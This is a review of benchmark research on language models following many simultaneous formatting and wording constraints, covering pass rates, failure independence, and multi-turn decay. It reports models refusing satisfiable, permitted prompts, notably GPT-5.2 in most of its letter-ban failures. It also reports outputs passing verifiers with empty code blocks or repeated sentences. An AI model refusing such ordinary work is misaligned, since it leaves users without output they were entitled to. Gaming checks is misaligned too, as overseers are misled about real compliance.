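IFEval has at most three constraints per prompt, but a company that writes standing instructions for a chatbot may need a certain format, length, tone and vocabulary in every answer. Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation, the benchmark in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measures what happens as the number of constraints in a prompt rises from 1 to 12. It has 36 types of constraint, and verifiers check every constraint in a prompt. A typical prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs that includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" and has no word longer than eight letters.

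Before any prompt is given to a model, a program discards combinations of constraints that no text could satisfy, such as requiring three sentences whose first letters spell a five-letter word. It discards about 98% of random combinations of 12 constraints.

The benchmark uses two scores. The per-constraint pass rate is the share of individual constraints met, and the strict pass rate is the share of outputs that meet every constraint in their prompt. An output that meets three of its four constraints counts as three passes out of four in the first score and as a failure in the second.

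The two scores can be far apart even for a good model. If a model meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all ten about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). To meet all ten 95% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

### Results for fifteen models

Each score in the table below is an average over prompts of all sizes. The last column shows the smallest number of constraints at which the strict pass rate falls below 50%.

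| Model | Strict | Per constraint | Below half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | 79.8% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 49.6% | 67.0% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 42.1% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 31.6% | 55.6% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | 22.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.8% | 34.0% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.4% | 46.4% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 15.5% | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below a 50% success rate at three constraints or fewer, and 13 did so at four or fewer. The paper's table caption correctly puts 12 models between two and four, a range that excludes Kimi K2.6, which fell below 50% with a single constraint.

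Two things happen as constraints are added. More of them have to hold at once, and each one also becomes less likely to hold. Averaged over the models, the per-constraint rate follows

$$\text{rate}(k) = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1},$$

where $k$ is the number of constraints, so each addition lowers the rate by about 8% of its previous value. GPT-5.5 met a lone constraint 98.4% of the time. If that rate had held, the model would have met eight constraints together about 88% of the time. Its actual rate at eight was 80.2% per constraint, which multiplies out to only 17%. For this model, then, most of the predicted fall comes from constraints being harder to keep in company, and much less from the multiplication of small failure rates.

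### Do the failures simply multiply?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent. If so, the strict rate should be roughly the product of the per-constraint rates, but the averages seem inconsistent with that. At eight constraints, the average per-constraint rate is about 41%, and $0.41^8$ is 0.08%. The measured strict rate is 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

Much of the gap arises because a few strong models account for nearly all the successes, so the strict rate should be calculated for each model and then averaged.

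| Model | Per constraint, at eight | Multiplied out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | 17.1% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 66.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 50.2% | 0.4% |
| Each of the other eleven | 12.1% to 45.9% | 0.2% or less |
| Average of all fifteen | 41% | 1.5% |

That brings the prediction to 1.5%, still well short of 5.7%.

Differences in difficulty between constraints can raise the average strict rate further, but only if the easy constraints tend to appear in the same prompts. Suppose a model meets each of two easy constraints 90% of the time and each of two hard ones 30% of the time. If one prompt contains both easy constraints and another contains both hard ones, the strict rates are 81% and 9%, an average of 45%. If each prompt instead has one easy and one hard constraint, both strict rates are 27%. The average per-constraint rate is 60%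 in both cases. The program that discards impossible combinations could cause some of this clustering, because it removes some types of constraint more often than others.

The paper makes its own prediction for each prompt by multiplying the pass rates of the constraints in it. Models beat this prediction by about 4 points at eight constraints, but they also beat it by 26 points at one constraint, where there is nothing to multiply and should be no gap. The prediction apparently uses each constraint's pass rate averaged over prompts of every size, which is too low for short prompts, so the size of the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much passing one constraint depends on passing the others.

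Single models give a cleaner test, and both GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus met all the constraints in a prompt more often than they would have if failures were independent. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in prompts with six, which would give a strict rate of 40% under independence. Its actual strict rate was at least 50%, since it first fell below half at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus passed at least half of the prompts with five constraints, where independence would give 33%.

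The pairwise correlations support the same conclusion. The paper measures how often two constraints fail in the same response, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. The average is 0.067. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, are between constraints that depend on the same feature. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both an exact sentence count and an acrostic made from the sentences' first letters.

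Even an average correlation of 0.067 matters with eight constraints, because they form 28 pairs. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated successes, a correlation of that size would raise the predicted strict rate from 1.5% to about 2.7%. Responses that fail every constraint could account for the rest of the gap between the predicted and observed rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 30.2% of constraints when given eight. If each of its responses had met either all eight or none, that model alone would have added 2 percentage points to the average strict rate.

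Other researchers have found more interference between constraints. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, added between 1 and 20 instructions that a program could check to requests for advice. With one instruction, the share followed was about 96%. With twenty, it fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. But they deliberately included instructions that were impossible to follow together. For example, nine of the other instructions were incompatible with an instruction to output JSON. In the paper's opening example, GPT-5-mini followed the JSON instruction and broke four others as a result.

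Among the 216 pairs that a model could satisfy, Anand and Chattaraj report that about 12% failed together significantly more often than their separate failure rates predict. (That estimate is outside their confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%.) For instance, no answer had both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), who tested five models with up to 20 constraints, also describe pairs that help or hinder each other, and found that a constraint's position in the prompt matters. Vasileva randomized the order, and position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in her data. Near-independence may therefore be a feature of her screened set of constraints, and is risky to assume for an arbitrary list of instructions.

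### Refusals, missing tags and short budgets

Some of the recorded failures are refusals. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed, GPT-5.5 refused 17%, and Llama and Grok refused less than 1%. GPT-5.2 also refused in 443 of its 493 letter-ban failures. Counting a refusal as a failure is reasonable, because the prompt was possible and the user got no essay, but a refusal gives little evidence of how many constraints the model could have kept if it had tried.

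The prompt also includes an instruction to put the final answer between special tags, and the verifiers check only the text inside them. If the tags are missing, they check the whole response, including any reasoning the model wrote. If that reasoning includes "I must avoid the letter k", the response breaks the ban because the sentence contains a k. The reasoning will also make the word and sentence counts wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags correctly in only 47% of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%.

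The paper attributes DeepSeek's identical scores, 22.4% on both measures, to such wholesale failures. They probably contribute, but the match is partly a coincidence of how the measures weight prompts. The strict rate counts every prompt equally, while the per-constraint rate gives a prompt with twelve constraints twelve times the weight of a prompt with one. DeepSeek did much better on prompts with few constraints, so this weighting lowers its per-constraint rate. If prompts of each size, from one constraint to twelve, had equal weight, that rate would be 28%, higher than its strict rate.

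The limit on output length also affected the ranking. Claude 4.7 Opus could write up to 16,384 tokens per response, on the grounds that it needs extended reasoning, while the other models could write only 4,096. It ranked second with the larger limit and tenth with the smaller one. DeepSeek also improved in a separate run with a larger limit, falling below half at five constraints instead of three, without any other help.

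Other errors make models look better than they are. One constraint requires a certain number of code blocks, and 82% of the responses that passed it contained empty ones. Another requires sentence lengths to form a palindrome, so that the first sentence has as many words as the last, the second as many as the second-to-last, and so on. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted seven sentences, counted the words in each and revised them, but two of the three pairs still differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

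### Which constraints fail first

With each added constraint, the pass rate for constraints on structure and order, such as exact counts of words or sentences, falls by about 7.3% of its original value. The pass rate for constraints on particular words and letters falls by about half as much, 3.6%.

Vasileva suggests that the main difference is how long a model has to keep track of a requirement. A requirement to include a word is met once the model writes it, while a rule that every word must be unique applies until the last line. The verifiers give partial credit as well as a pass or fail, and she treats a gap between the average partial score and the pass rate as a sign that a model understood a constraint but couldn't maintain it. For unique words, the average partial score was 79% and the pass rate was 28%. Constraints with larger gaps tended to decay faster, with a correlation of about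 0.58.

That measure depends on how each verifier awards partial credit. A text of 48 words earns 96% of the credit for a 50-word target, while a faulty JSON object earns almost none. The letter ban is also an exception, since it has one of the largest differences but hardly decays.

Which constraints decay fastest is also unsettled. An earlier version of *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, with 30 constraints and 14 models, found that relational constraints, such as putting a list in the right order, decayed fastest. It also found no link between a constraint's decay and how hard it is to follow alone, while the later version found a moderate one. In both versions, reliable performance ends by about five or six constraints.

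Another 444 prompts contained constraints that no text could satisfy together, to test which one the models would follow. When a prompt banned a letter but required words containing it, the models included the words in 73% to 100% of cases and obeyed the ban in at most 7%. When a prompt both required and banned numerals, the models obeyed the ban in 84% to 91% of cases and met the requirement in at most 4%. When sentences had to alternate between short and long but also grow steadily longer, the models followed the alternation in 56% of cases and the steady growth in 7%.

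Learned defaults could explain the outcomes that the paper describes as priorities, without any weighing of one rule against another. In all three conflicts, the models followed the constraint that required less change from a normal answer. Most models break a letter ban about half the time even when nothing conflicts with it. An essay without numerals is easy to write by default, and a refusal in plain words also contains none. Alternating sentence lengths are closer to ordinary prose than steadily growing ones.

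### Load and default in the letter ban

A model can fail to follow a long list of constraints even when none of them conflicts with its learned defaults. The table roughly separates the difficulty of handling many constraints from the difficulty of going against a default, by comparing how often models met a constraint on its own with how often they met it across prompts of all sizes.

| Constraint | Alone | All prompts |
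|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| First letters of sentences spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| Forbidden word | 98% | 90% |
| Forbidden letter | 47% | 51% |

Models miss the paragraph count almost entirely because of load. Every model can write three paragraphs when that is the only instruction, but models often fail to do so when given many constraints at once. Load has little effect on whether they avoid the forbidden word. That constraint probably also met little resistance from a default, since an arbitrary word is unlikely to come up in a short essay.

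The forbidden-letter constraint involves both, but mostly the default. The benchmark bans letters that are the fifth to fifteenth most common in English. One of them, *l*, makes up about 4% of English letters, so an ordinary 50-word text of about 235 letters would contain about nine. The chance of its containing none by accident is about one in 12,000. A 47% pass rate therefore means that the instruction removes nearly every instance of the letter but still fails about half the time, much as a ban on em dashes can remove most of them without producing an essay that has none.

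Additional constraints made little difference to how often models followed the letter ban. With eight or more, models followed it 45% of the time, nearly as often as when it was the only constraint. The longer prompts may have made the ban easier to follow in some ways, because a word limit leaves fewer places for the letter to appear, and the compatibility check removes prompts in which another constraint requires the banned letter.

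Vasileva offers a different explanation, that models use the forbidden letter at the start or not at all. In 71% of genuine failures, the letter first appeared in the first fifth of the response, and the median position was 8% of the way through. But if nine violations were scattered at random through a text, the median position of the first would be about 7% of the way through, so a steady failure rate would also produce an early first violation. Counting the later violations would show which explanation is right.

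The strength of the default should also vary with the letter. *Gatsby Without the 'E'* (2025) had language models rewrite the same passage from *The Great Gatsby* without each letter of the alphabet in turn. One version avoided *b*, for example, by replacing "remember" with "keep in mind". The quality of the rewrites, as measured by a similarity score, fell linearly as the share of banned characters increased.

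*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested models on many instructions with hardly any conflict by requiring up to 500 keywords in a business report. With 500 keywords, the best of 20 models followed 68% of the instructions. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 blog post by Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI, reran the test and reported that newer models could handle many more instructions. If this result holds up, including keywords has become much easier for models, but that doesn't imply the same progress on exact counts or banned letters, which require something other than remembering a list.

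### Planning, self-correction and retries

Vasileva tried three ways to raise the strict rate, each on three models. In the first, Vasileva prompted the model to plan before writing. A control prompt had the same output budget but no instruction to plan. At eight constraints, the fitted per-constraint rate was 63.9% with a plan and 64.0% without. GPT-5.5 fell below half at seven constraints with the plan and at eight without.

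Planning may have failed because the model's work was already organised. In the palindrome example, Claude understood the rule and worked methodically, but it couldn't keep the word counts exact while revising. Models that reason before answering may also plan without being told to.

The second method showed the model its own answer and asked it to check and revise it. This raised the strict rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. With revision, GPT-5.5's strict rate fell below half at eight constraints instead of seven.

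The third method generated five answers and counted a success if any of them met every constraint. Claude 4.6 Opus gained two constraints, moving from three to five. If a prompt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts succeed with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - p)^5,$$

which turns 20% into 67%. The measured gains peaked at 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 points this formula predicted.

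The formula is too optimistic because prompts differ. If every prompt succeeds one time in five, the strict rate is 20% and retries help a great deal. The rate is also 20% if a fifth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, but then retries don't help. The results lie between these extremes. Nearly all the answers differed in wording, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. Retries are also useful only if something can pick out the successful answer, which is easy with a verifier but harder when the constraint is on meaning.

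Anand and Chattaraj instead had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the prompt's list of instructions once, grouping related ones and stating which should take priority in a conflict. With 8 to 20 instructions, the share that GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11 percentage points and the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed rose by 3.3, but there was no reliable difference for Sonnet itself. Reordering the instructions by category without rewriting them barely helped the two weaker models, so the rewriting seems to matter. Some of the benefit may come from the priority notes, which would help little in a prompt without contradictions.

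### Constraints stated many turns earlier

A constraint can also be hard to keep because the user stated it many turns earlier. *SEQUOR* simulates 50-turn conversations in which a user with a fixed profession and interests asks a series of everyday questions. The constraints come from real conversations with chatbots. Unlike most benchmarks, *SEQUOR* first measures what models do by default. The researchers had four small models answer 100 tasks without each constraint, and kept the constraint only if at least 70% of the answers broke it.

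When the user gave one constraint in the first turn, average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three constraints in the first turn, it fell by 38%. When the user introduced the three one at a time, it fell by 63%, though in that setting the last turn also had two more constraints than the first. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, fell by up to 12%, 25% and 40% in the same three settings.

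Constraints seem harder for models to follow when they are added gradually, even when the final number is the same. Once all three were in force, average accuracy was lower than in conversations that started with three. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar decline as constraints accumulate. Under one of its methods, the open model gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth.

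The LLM judge that scored *SEQUOR* wrongly failed about 12% of compliant answers in a check, so the accuracies are probably too low, but that alone wouldn't make them fall over time. A more serious problem is that some conversations exceeded the models' input limits, and the program then dropped the oldest turns, along with any constraints in them. This can't fully explain the decline, because accuracy also fell by 27% in a setting where every active constraint was at most 15 turns old.

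Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found almost no decline in compliance over shorter conversations. They gave seven models one lasting constraint and checked compliance at five points. Average compliance was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied only 62.4% of the time overall and, judging from the percentages, accounted for 47 of the 79 failures.

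They also made two copies of each conversation, asking the model to do the next task in one and to restate the constraint in the other. In 88.6% of failures, the model could restate the constraint it had broken. As in Kruthof's experiment, this means the model hadn't lost the instruction in these failures, but it doesn't identify what overrode it. The sample is small, and GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the tested models.

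In *SEQUOR*, when the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41. A long conversation therefore doesn't prevent a model from following an instruction it has just received. Older instructions may weaken because they are further back in the conversation, or the model's own earlier answers may act as examples once one of them has broken the rule. Restating the same constraint at turn 41, with and without the earlier violations in the conversation, would separate these explanations.
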